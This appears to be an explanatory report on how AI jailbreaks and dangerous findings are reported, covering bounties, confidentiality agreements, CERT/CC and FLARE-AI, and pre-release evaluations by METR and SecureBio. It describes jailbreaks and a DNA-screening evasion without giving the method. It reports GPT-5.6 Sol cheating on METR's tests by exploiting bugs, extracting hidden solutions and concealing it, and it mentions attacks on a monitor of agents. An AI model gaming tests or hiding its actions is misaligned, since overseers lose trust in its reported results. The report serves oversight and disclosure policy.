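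Grading has changed a little since August. Tom's Hardware reports that the Frontier Model Forum published a draft rating framework in November and wants it to become a standard across companies. The framework is for cyberattacks, so Anthropic and OpenAI can keep grading biology jailbreaks with their private rubrics. A shared scale also wouldn't let researchers appeal scores assigned by a company's own staff.

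### Google's objection to jailbreak bounties

Google argues that a bounty is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Its earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security flaws, which should be closed, from the potential for abuse, which is often inherent in a useful feature. Under those rules, the company should protect such a feature from large-scale misuse but need not switch it off.

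This argument has some merit. A model learns when to refuse from examples, and CNAS explains that no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so attackers can always look for gaps. Paying for each gap could cost a company a lot without making the model much safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic built a classifier within three weeks of Amazon's report, which supports their reply, though the classifier targeted a single technique. Google may be right about the general problem and still be able to stop a particular jailbreak quickly.

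Google's argument also justifies not paying for jailbreak reports much better than it justifies not accepting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's products. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the complaint. They could also fill in a form for unlawful content, which warned that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Both tools are for complaints about individual answers and have no place to describe a method that produces hundreds of them. If the fix does take long-term work, the people doing that work would presumably want to know the method.

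### Legal risks for testers

Probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, whatever the reason. The most likely penalty is a ban, which ends the research on that model and may lock the researcher out of an account used for other work. A company could also sue for breach of contract.

Computer-misuse law carries heavier penalties but is probably less of a danger. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to access information does not break this law merely by doing so for an improper purpose. A tester who types prompts into an ordinary account therefore faces fairly little legal risk, but the risk is much greater for one who opens a new account after a ban or uses a jailbroken AI agent to get into somebody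 else's computer. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting security flaws. It is debatable whether a prompt that gets a model to describe a weapon reveals a security flaw in that sense.

Company safe harbours have the same problem. Anthropic promises in its public bounty terms not to take legal action over good-faith efforts to find and disclose "vulnerabilities" in line with its policy. Under that policy, the bounty is for flaws in infrastructure and code, and jailbreaks are out of scope, but Anthropic still invites people to email them. A tester could reasonably argue that an invited report follows the policy, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is no clearer, because it applies to technical vulnerabilities in the company's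 information systems.

Some of the conditions are also hard to apply to jailbreaks. For example, researchers must not exploit a vulnerability more than is needed to prove it exists. Reading one private record may be enough to prove a flaw in a website, but proving that a jailbreak is universal requires getting harmful answers to many different questions, which could look like excessive exploitation. Anthropic also promises only to refrain from legal action, so it could still close a researcher's account, and prosecutors could still bring charges regardless of any company's promise.

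A company can easily write a clearer promise. In 2024 OpenAI told researchers not to report model problems through its security bounty and offered no reward for them in most cases, but it expressly extended its safe harbour to research on those problems, provided the research followed its policy. Anthropic instead authorises participants in its biology bounty to attack a designated copy of the model. In return they must sign the confidentiality agreement, so the researchers with the clearest permission to test are among the least free to discuss their results.

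### Confidentiality agreements

Anthropic's agreement prohibits participants in the biology bounty from disclosing any jailbreak without its express consent, "even resolved ones". The prohibition also covers the questions, classifiers, models and names of other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit. OpenAI's April terms restricted disclosure of all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

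Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Neither agreement clearly allows a finder to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, a serious omission because jailbreaks often transfer between models. In April 2025, for example, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* warned about two that affected a range of companies' services. Anthropic's terms also contain no exception for telling a government. Because finders must stay silent even after a jailbreak is fixed, outsiders cannot find out how many universal jailbreaks have been reported to a company or how long it took to fix them.

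The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks also stops the people who found them from saying publicly that a fix has failed. A complaint published this week alleges such a failure. According to the Greek technology site iGuRu (2026), a security researcher had reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market flotation, the researcher retried one, called Inception, and says that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. Anthropic reportedly did not answer the researcher's further messages. This is one person's claim, published under an automated news byline without Anthropic's side. If the researcher had made the same discovery in the biology bounty, they would have needed Anthropic's permission to tell anyone outside the company.

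The agreements may also drive away good testers. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's paper for Anthropic, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who worked in the field and thought an agreement was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many testers stay away. Those who do can keep a jailbreak to themselves, post it online or sell it to criminals, which Anthropic has warned researchers might do if they lack a legitimate and well-paid channel.

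AI companies have good reasons for some secrecy about jailbreaks. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company fixes it, anyone can use it. Publishing details of the company's classifiers would help later attackers, and publishing its test questions would reveal which information it considers most dangerous. A fixed jailbreak may also work again with small changes, so it can be worth keeping secret for longer than a fixed software flaw.

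Software companies face some of these problems too, and the main AI developers set them strict deadlines. From January 2027, when Anthropic's models find serious flaws in software, Anthropic will give the software's maker 30 days instead of 90 before making the flaws public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If the maker does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the matter to an outside coordinator. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, publishes details after 90 days even if there is no fix, and plans to shorten this to 30 days in 2028. Neither deadline applies to jailbreaks that outsiders report to Anthropic or Google.

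The contrast is awkward for both companies, but partly defensible. When someone publishes a software flaw, users can install the fix or switch off the affected program. Users of a hosted AI model cannot repair it themselves, so publication mainly puts pressure on the developer. However, Anthropic shortened its deadline partly because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. If other people can also rediscover a jailbreak, keeping it secret protects the public for less time than the company might hope.

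Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the harmful answers and full prompts confidential permanently, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. These agreements would keep nearly all the protection against misuse. Companies would mainly lose control over the news that someone had beaten their safeguards, and that control is hard to defend as a safety measure.

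### Fear of liability as an explanation for silence

A developer might also ignore a report for fear of being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies may avoid documenting the risks of their models because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A jailbreak report could be especially useful to plaintiffs because, if someone later used the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims could argue that the company knew about the danger and failed to act.

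Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite as evidence OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and its withdrawal of support after a public backlash. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. The episode shows that OpenAI cares about liability, as any large company would, but it is no evidence of how the staff who read jailbreak reports decide whether to answer them.

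Liability alone can't explain why xAI did not answer an email while OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to send them jailbreaks, since all three companies are exposed to much the same American law. Paying for jailbreaks also creates records that a company worried about negligence would want to avoid. OpenAI has also fixed a ChatGPT jailbreak that an independent researcher, Dave Kuszmar, reported through CERT/CC, and a company spokesperson thanked him in the public notice.

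Silence would be a poor legal defence. Barton-Cooper still has the email, and xAI's automated response is evidence that it arrived. A plaintiff could use both, and xAI would have no record showing that it investigated promptly. A lawyer might more plausibly advise a company not to invite jailbreak reports at all, or to accept them only under a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that liability "may" be part of the reason for the silence, and no internal document or former employee has confirmed it. An overworked safety team or a badly monitored inbox would explain xAI's silence just as well.

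## Proposals for a shared reporting channel

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots has to report it to each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Software has had a shared channel since 1988, when CERT/CC began coordinating reports of security flaws. The main proposals for AI all borrow from it.

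### How CERT/CC handles a software flaw

CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. When a flaw affects several companies' products, the process usually goes like this:

1. The finder fills in a web form. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It declines some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time.
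2. CERT/CC contacts the companies and plans a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt to reach them.
3. Each company answers through VINCE, CERT/CC's online case system. It says whether the flaw is real, whether a release already fixes it and, if not, when a fix might be ready.
4. CERT/CC helps to develop and test the fix if necessary. It also warns companies that build on the faulty product, and tries to get them the fix privately before publication.
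5. One or two weeks before publication, the companies and the finder see a draft of the public notice. The flaw also gets a number in CVE, the standard catalogue of known software flaws.
6. CERT/CC publishes the notice. The companies and the finder usually publish their own accounts too.

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45-day period applies whether or not a fix exists. Companies can negotiate, and CERT/CC allows more time when, for example, the repair requires a change to an industry standard. CERT/CC makes the final decision about its own notices, but the finder can still publish at any time. A company therefore can't suppress a report, although it can under the confidentiality terms of the biology bounties.

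Before publication, CERT/CC may also inform outside experts, its sponsors, companies whose products are unaffected, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes are at risk. The operators usually can't repair the product, but they can prepare for an attack.

### The jailbreaks CERT/CC has coordinated

CERT/CC has already put AI jailbreaks through this process. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak of a single OpenAI model. Its April 2025 notice covered two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on many companies' chatbots. Dave Kuszmar reported one, which affected eight services, and Jacob Liddle reported the other, which affected seven.

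The companies got different amounts of warning. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days, Meta 38 and X 17. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but the notice gives no notification date for Microsoft.

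It is also hard to tell who fixed what. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but its notice includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek among the services affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak but also recorded it as unaffected. It recorded the other six companies' status as unknown. Kuszmar's jailbreak was called Inception, and a researcher now says a jailbreak of the same name still works on Claude. CERT/CC can publish without a company's consent, but it can't make the company fix its model or keep it fixed.

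CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own. Its policy would be harder to apply to a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions, because CERT/CC usually publishes sooner when a threat is especially serious. Users of a chatbot can do little to stop someone else from asking it about nerve agents, so early publication would mostly help attackers.

### Three designs for AI

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a government office receive evidence of dangerous capabilities that can also serve defence, and pass it to whoever can protect the public. The 2025 proposal that Longpre and Appel summarised, which has 34 authors, covers AI flaws of every kind and combines a standard report, legal protection for testers and a new coordination centre. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) then built an online form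 that can send one report to many organisations. They released it on 1 July 2026.

| Design | Contents of a report | Recipients | Embargo | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | Developer or evaluator, model, sensitivity, all dangerous capability tests and results, safeguards, response plans, computing power used in training | A government coordinator, then agencies and companies able to respond | No fixed length; defenders should get as much time as possible | The coordinator chooses recipients; a lead agency organises the response |
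| Longpre and Appel | System, time, description, steps to reproduce, policies violated, tags for setting priorities, how often the flaw appears | A coordination centre, then everyone affected and eventually the public | Set by the centre, which also handles requests for more time | The centre |
| FLARE-AI, by Longpre and colleagues | Six required fields: reporter, system, type of flaw, description, impact and time; up to 30 in all | Organisations the reporter selects | None of its own; a report can carry a request for one | The reporter chooses recipients; each recipient decides what to do |

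### A government coordinator for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. At the time, an executive order required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. The authors thought the order's legal basis was weak and asked Congress for a stronger reporting duty, with penalties for failing to report. Under their proposal, contractors, academics and whistleblowers could also report directly to a coordinator. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposal would now need a new legal basis.

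The proposed office would have 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Staff would sort the reports by type of danger and send them to working groups. The health department would lead on biological weapons, CISA on cyberattacks and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. No agency is the obvious lead for models that escape human control, so the office would handle those reports itself. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

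Because a dangerous capability can't be patched, the authors want to use the warning time to protect its likely targets. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer finds during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, the developer tightens security around the model, and federal agencies use the model to find weaknesses and get them repaired. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

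That example is favourable because it assumes that operators install repairs promptly and that there is a year's lead, well above the four to seven months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models. The authors' biological case is less favourable. Academics discover that a design tool can produce plausible new viruses, and a military laboratory confirms it. The responses include better screening of DNA orders, checks on the tool's users and work on vaccines, all of which take time. The authors assume that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

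They also acknowledge that early warning helps only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Attackers can get an open-weight model from the day it is released, and they may remain unaware of the capability only until somebody else runs the same test. The design is therefore most useful for a closed model that its developer has not yet released.

A coordinator that holds all these reports would be an attractive target for spies. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore leave model architectures, training data and training techniques out of the reports, and send other recipients less than the coordinator receives. But the coordinator would still know which models had the most dangerous capabilities, where developers had trained those models, and what plans existed for dealing with the dangers. A thief could use those records to decide which model to steal.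 O'Brien and colleagues call for extremely strong security, which would be difficult for a new office that also has to exchange reports with many agencies and companies.

Some finders would also need legal protection. Under US law, a person who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. Proving that a model's recipe for an illegal drug works could require making the drug. Reporting to the government does not remove either legal risk, so O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to develop legally protected ways to report.

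### A standard report and a coordination centre

In their 2025 proposal, Longpre and Appel want evaluators to state how often a model gives the bad answer to relevant prompts, because a model can respond differently each time and one screenshot doesn't show how reliable a jailbreak is. They also propose a safe harbour for testers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the safe harbour should protect testers from punitive account bans, which Anthropic's public promise does not cover.

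The Disclosure Coordination Center would send reports to the developer and also to data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center rather than the companies would decide how long to wait before publication. Longpre and Appel do not suggest a standard length for this period.

The authors define flaws broadly, counting invented facts and racial bias in medical imaging along with failures of safeguards. These all deserve attention, but staff could struggle to pick out the rare weapons jailbreak from many ordinary complaints. Software coordinators already have this problem. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, participants said that AI is driving up the number of reports, which adds to the work of checking and repairing flaws. The system proposed by O'Brien and colleagues would receive far fewer reports because it covers only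 a few dangerous capabilities.

In April 2025 the team was discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. FLARE-AI has since provided the form and the routing, but it relies on existing bodies such as CERT/CC to do the centre's work.

### A finding sent through FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The number of fields ranged from 7 on an OpenAI form to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients of reports wanted more detail, while people who find flaws warned that long forms would put them off. FLARE-AI is a compromise, with a short set of required questions and others that appear only when they are relevant.

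Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak that gets chemical weapon instructions from two companies' hosted chatbots and a third company's open-weight model. The researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions, reporting that the flaw has not already caused harm, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If it did involve such material, the website would end the submission and direct the researcher to the proper authorities, since merely possessing the material can be a crime.

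The researcher then names the three models and their versions, and may add contact details. Other fields cover the likely harm, its severity for individuals and society, the steps to reproduce the jailbreak and any plans to publish. Longpre and colleagues describe a check for child abuse images but none for weapons material. The researcher can upload evidence files, but has to know to remove the dangerous parts first.

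On the last page, the website preselects the three developers, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. The researcher removes the databases, keeps CERT/CC and asks for an embargo. At launch, Zhu and colleagues said only a few organisations were receiving reports directly, so the researcher may have to download the report and email it to some of the developers. Their inboxes may be no better monitored than before.

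CERT/CC is one of the connected recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports arrive in VINCE, where CERT/CC staff and the institute's AI incident team review them. If they take the case, they can look for the same weakness in other companies' products and might warn a developer whose model the researcher never tried.

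CERT/CC's usual 45 days then begin. Suppose the first company blocks the jailbreak within two weeks, the second never replies, and the third publishes corrected weights. On day 45, CERT/CC has to decide whether to publish while the second chatbot is still vulnerable. Waiting might help with that chatbot, but people will keep old copies of the open-weight model, so the full prompt will never be safe to publish. CERT/CC could describe the problem without the prompt, which would put some pressure on the second company. The researcher could still post everything, because CERT/CC's rules allow finders to do so.

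That freedom is a sensible protection against companies that ignore reports, but it is risky when the report contains a way to get weapon instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a stricter clearinghouse, which would check submitters' identities and bind them to limited confidentiality terms. It would grade each jailbreak against a common standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, the finder could publish and collect a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

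If the open-weight model had answered the researcher's questions without a jailbreak, FLARE-AI would accept the report, but CERT/CC might have little to offer. CERT/CC's process is meant to produce a fix, and it can decline cases where it adds no value. The health and security agencies in O'Brien and colleagues' design would be more useful recipients.

FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default, which partly avoids the danger of a central store. But every recipient gets a copy, so a report sent to ten organisations can leak from any of them. Longpre and colleagues also describe planned connections that would let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk, which would seem to require somebody to store the reports.

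### Whether companies would take part

Developers can ignore FLARE-AI, and the 2025 proposal would not compel them to cooperate with the centre. O'Brien and colleagues found that AI companies worried that trade secrets would leak and that sharing test results with competitors might break antitrust law. US authorities said in 2014 that exchanging information about cyber threats would not normally break it. Results on dangerous capabilities are more sensitive, since they can also reveal how good a competitor's unreleased model is.

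The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is the industry's own channel. Members have exchanged jailbreaks under it, but outsiders don't know how many, how quickly, or whether any recipient changed its model as a result. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked the members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same weakness. Confidential exchanges would leave little evidence, so this finding doesn't show that the Forum's channel is unused.

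FLARE-AI has some support from the same companies. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were among those consulted, and several organisations that influenced the design have promised to connect to it. No one from xAI or a Chinese developer took part in the consultation. CERT/CC reached both X and DeepSeek in 2025 without any such agreement, and the only company statement it published came from DeepSeek.

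## Evaluators under contract and their right to publish

Developers also invite outsiders to test their models before release. These evaluators can easily get a report to the developer, because it asked for one. The terms the two sides agreed on before testing largely determine whether anyone else sees the findings.

Few of these agreements are public, but some evaluators describe the conditions they work under. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release on 26 June 2026, but under different terms.

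### Access, time and money

According to METR (2026), OpenAI let METR send requests to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, which has no content filters and has not learned to refuse. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk assessment. The model stayed on OpenAI's systems throughout.

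Evaluators are often short of time, which may leave them with less to publish even when they have the right to publish freely. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. For OpenAI's later Astra model, SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four, though the standard it follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests as a result.

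Evaluators differ on whether to take the developer's money. SecureBio says in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that it asks some companies to cover the cost of tests, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and discloses the funding in its public reports. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing that the companies provide. It has disclosed that the free computing and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

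That incentive would remain even if the money came from somewhere else. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator's funding depends on the company it is testing. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR therefore hardly needs such a fund, but it still depends on OpenAI for access to unreleased OpenAI models.

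### Confidentiality and the review of drafts

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the steps the evaluator takes to keep developers' secrets. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them against confirming that it has no access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access.

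METR staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies. A researcher who saw something alarming in an unreleased model could not hint at it in an interview, so the official report matters a great deal.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says this at the top of the report and gives the sensitivity of the information it had received as the reason. That reason explains the legal review, since lawyers can check for trade secrets, but it is a weaker explanation for the review by communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's image. Readers have no earlier draft to compare with the approved text.

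SecureBio also shows developers its drafts, but on narrower terms. A developer can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but cannot remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous biological information. It tells readers whether any redacted material affects the conclusions.

METR used a third arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, on the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them. The agreements covered access to models, a review of non-public information and a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate them. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report (backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*). This seems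 to leave METR free to reach its own conclusions, though readers can more easily dismiss a conclusion if the public report leaves out the evidence for it.

An evaluator can also check the developer's own report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its March 2026 review, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version and promised to publish an updated review if the revisions materially affected its opinions. METR could not reveal the redacted passages, but it could tell the public if the published version gave a different impression from the unredacted one.

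For most models, the developer also publishes a general report called a system card, which often mentions outside tests. The developer chooses how much of an evaluator's work to include. NPR found that details of how evaluators reached their results can be scant. Where SecureBio considers disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

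### What the public learned about GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is fairly informative about both the test conditions and the results. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests and suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. The version OpenAI planned to release scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. On World-Class Bio, a test of facts known to only a handful of specialists, it scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

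SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio also asked it to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening software of companies that sell made-to-order DNA. The railfree version set a record, reliably finding a known method that evades one commercial screening algorithm, though SecureBio considers the method inconvenient in practice. The release version refused the task.

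After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. This is arguably the most useful figure in the report for deciding whether to worry about the model, because it describes the version customers had. SecureBio's summary does not mention any change OpenAI made in response.

The summary omits the name of the screening algorithm and the method that defeats it. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions private and gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to pass. These omissions are easy to defend, but they make the results harder to check. Another laboratory could still run its own tests on the released model, though it would need OpenAI's help to get a railfree version.

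METR's report was less flattering to OpenAI, even though OpenAI had to approve it. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other publicly available model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

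eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives an estimate of 11.3 hours if the model's cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI's right of approval did not keep this embarrassing result from the public. Approval could still do harm, because any finding that OpenAI had blocked would be missing from the report.

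### The AI Evaluator Forum

SecureBio's terms build on AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Several organisations have adopted the standard. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI systems, hosted the Forum's public launch, where speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND were due to appear (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*).

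AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, covering access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its own analysis, the reporting of methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. To meet these conditions, SecureBio discloses which model versions it tested and for how long. If its access was too limited to judge a risk properly, SecureBio says so in the public report.

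The standard works mainly through disclosure. SecureBio could not make OpenAI grant 20 business days for Astra, but it could tell readers that it got four, which is more than most readers of a system card learn. But disclosure puts little pressure on a developer that doesn't mind the criticism, and SecureBio went ahead with the evaluation despite the shorter time.

SecureBio's published practices also contain no commitment to warn a government or another developer about a dangerous result, though SecureBio may consult government representatives when deciding whether information is too hazardous to publish.

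### Whether companies act on published findings

Publication is more useful if companies respond to it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, 2026), from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, looked for public evidence that companies do.

Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' published safety frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk.

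They then searched for a response to each of the 179. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers did not respond much more often. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case of binding action.

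The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because the study counts a company that quietly repaired its model the same as one that did nothing. It also counts a company that announced a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator in the same way. Confidentiality agreements may also stop an evaluator from reporting a repair that it knows about. Findings from the summer of 2026 were only a few months old when the study appeared in November. Deciding which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate required judgment, so another team might have reached a somewhat different number.

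The sample also excludes findings that evaluators never published. It would omit Amazon's paper on Claude Fable 5, although that paper led to a new classifier that Anthropic publicly linked to Amazon's report. It would also omit a jailbreak submitted to a biology bounty under a confidentiality agreement. The study therefore can't show whether companies respond better or worse to private reports than to public ones.

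It does establish that the public usually has no way to find out. Companies could change that with fairly little effort. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and detailed what OpenAI did about them. Casper and colleagues want formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

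### The September 2026 pledge

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would expand their work with outside evaluators. Anthropic gave staff from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

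Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) rejects in its title the idea that such promises of access prove safety, and discusses how to make the results of that access useful. METR's work illustrates the difference between access and evidence. METR had the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought, but still could not produce a reliable time horizon. But in October, one METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. They had a specific claim to test and enough time to test it. A consultant working in a company's offices without either may produce very little evidence.

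On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four measures in the accord. Each company should:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
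2. give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring and other controls work;
3. have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord was a change of direction for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted the likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often worry that AI could cause human extinction. David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

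The document has no legal force and contains no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The auditor's task is also narrower than SecureBio's or METR's. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, which need not involve measuring what the model can do.

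The accord provides for reporting results only to the board committee. None of the four measures requires the company to publish the auditor's report, send it to the government or warn other developers. A company could keep the pledge in full while the public learned only that an audit had taken place.

| Arrangement | Who receives the results | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
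| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI and the public | Communications and legal staff approve the text |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Each company privately, then the public | Companies approve the use of non-public evidence |
| SecureBio, all assessments | The developer, then the public where SecureBio considers it appropriate | Confidential business information only |
| September accord | A committee of the company's board | Complete, unless the auditor's contract provides otherwise |

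The companies agreed on 3 December to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. These promises are still voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The difference between hiring an "auditor" and an "evaluator" also matters, although the accord treats them as alternatives. METR once asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes them as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under confidentiality agreements, that did not provide meaningful oversight. Calling the same arrangement an audit would not give the evaluator any more rights.

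### Developer review or a right to publish

Developers have sound reasons to read a report before it comes out. Details of a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring could help someone exploit it before OpenAI fixed it. A developer may also notice that an evaluator used the wrong settings and so underestimated the model. Companies would also be very unlikely to show anyone a model's raw chain of thought if competitors might later read it in a public report. Earlier in 2026, attackers targeted METR's own systems and stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

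The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that a report on biological risks can itself increase the danger by drawing attention to ways of misusing AI, and proposes three levels of disclosure. According to a summary by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute treats openness as the default and wants evaluators to explain their purpose and methods clearly, but to withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks.

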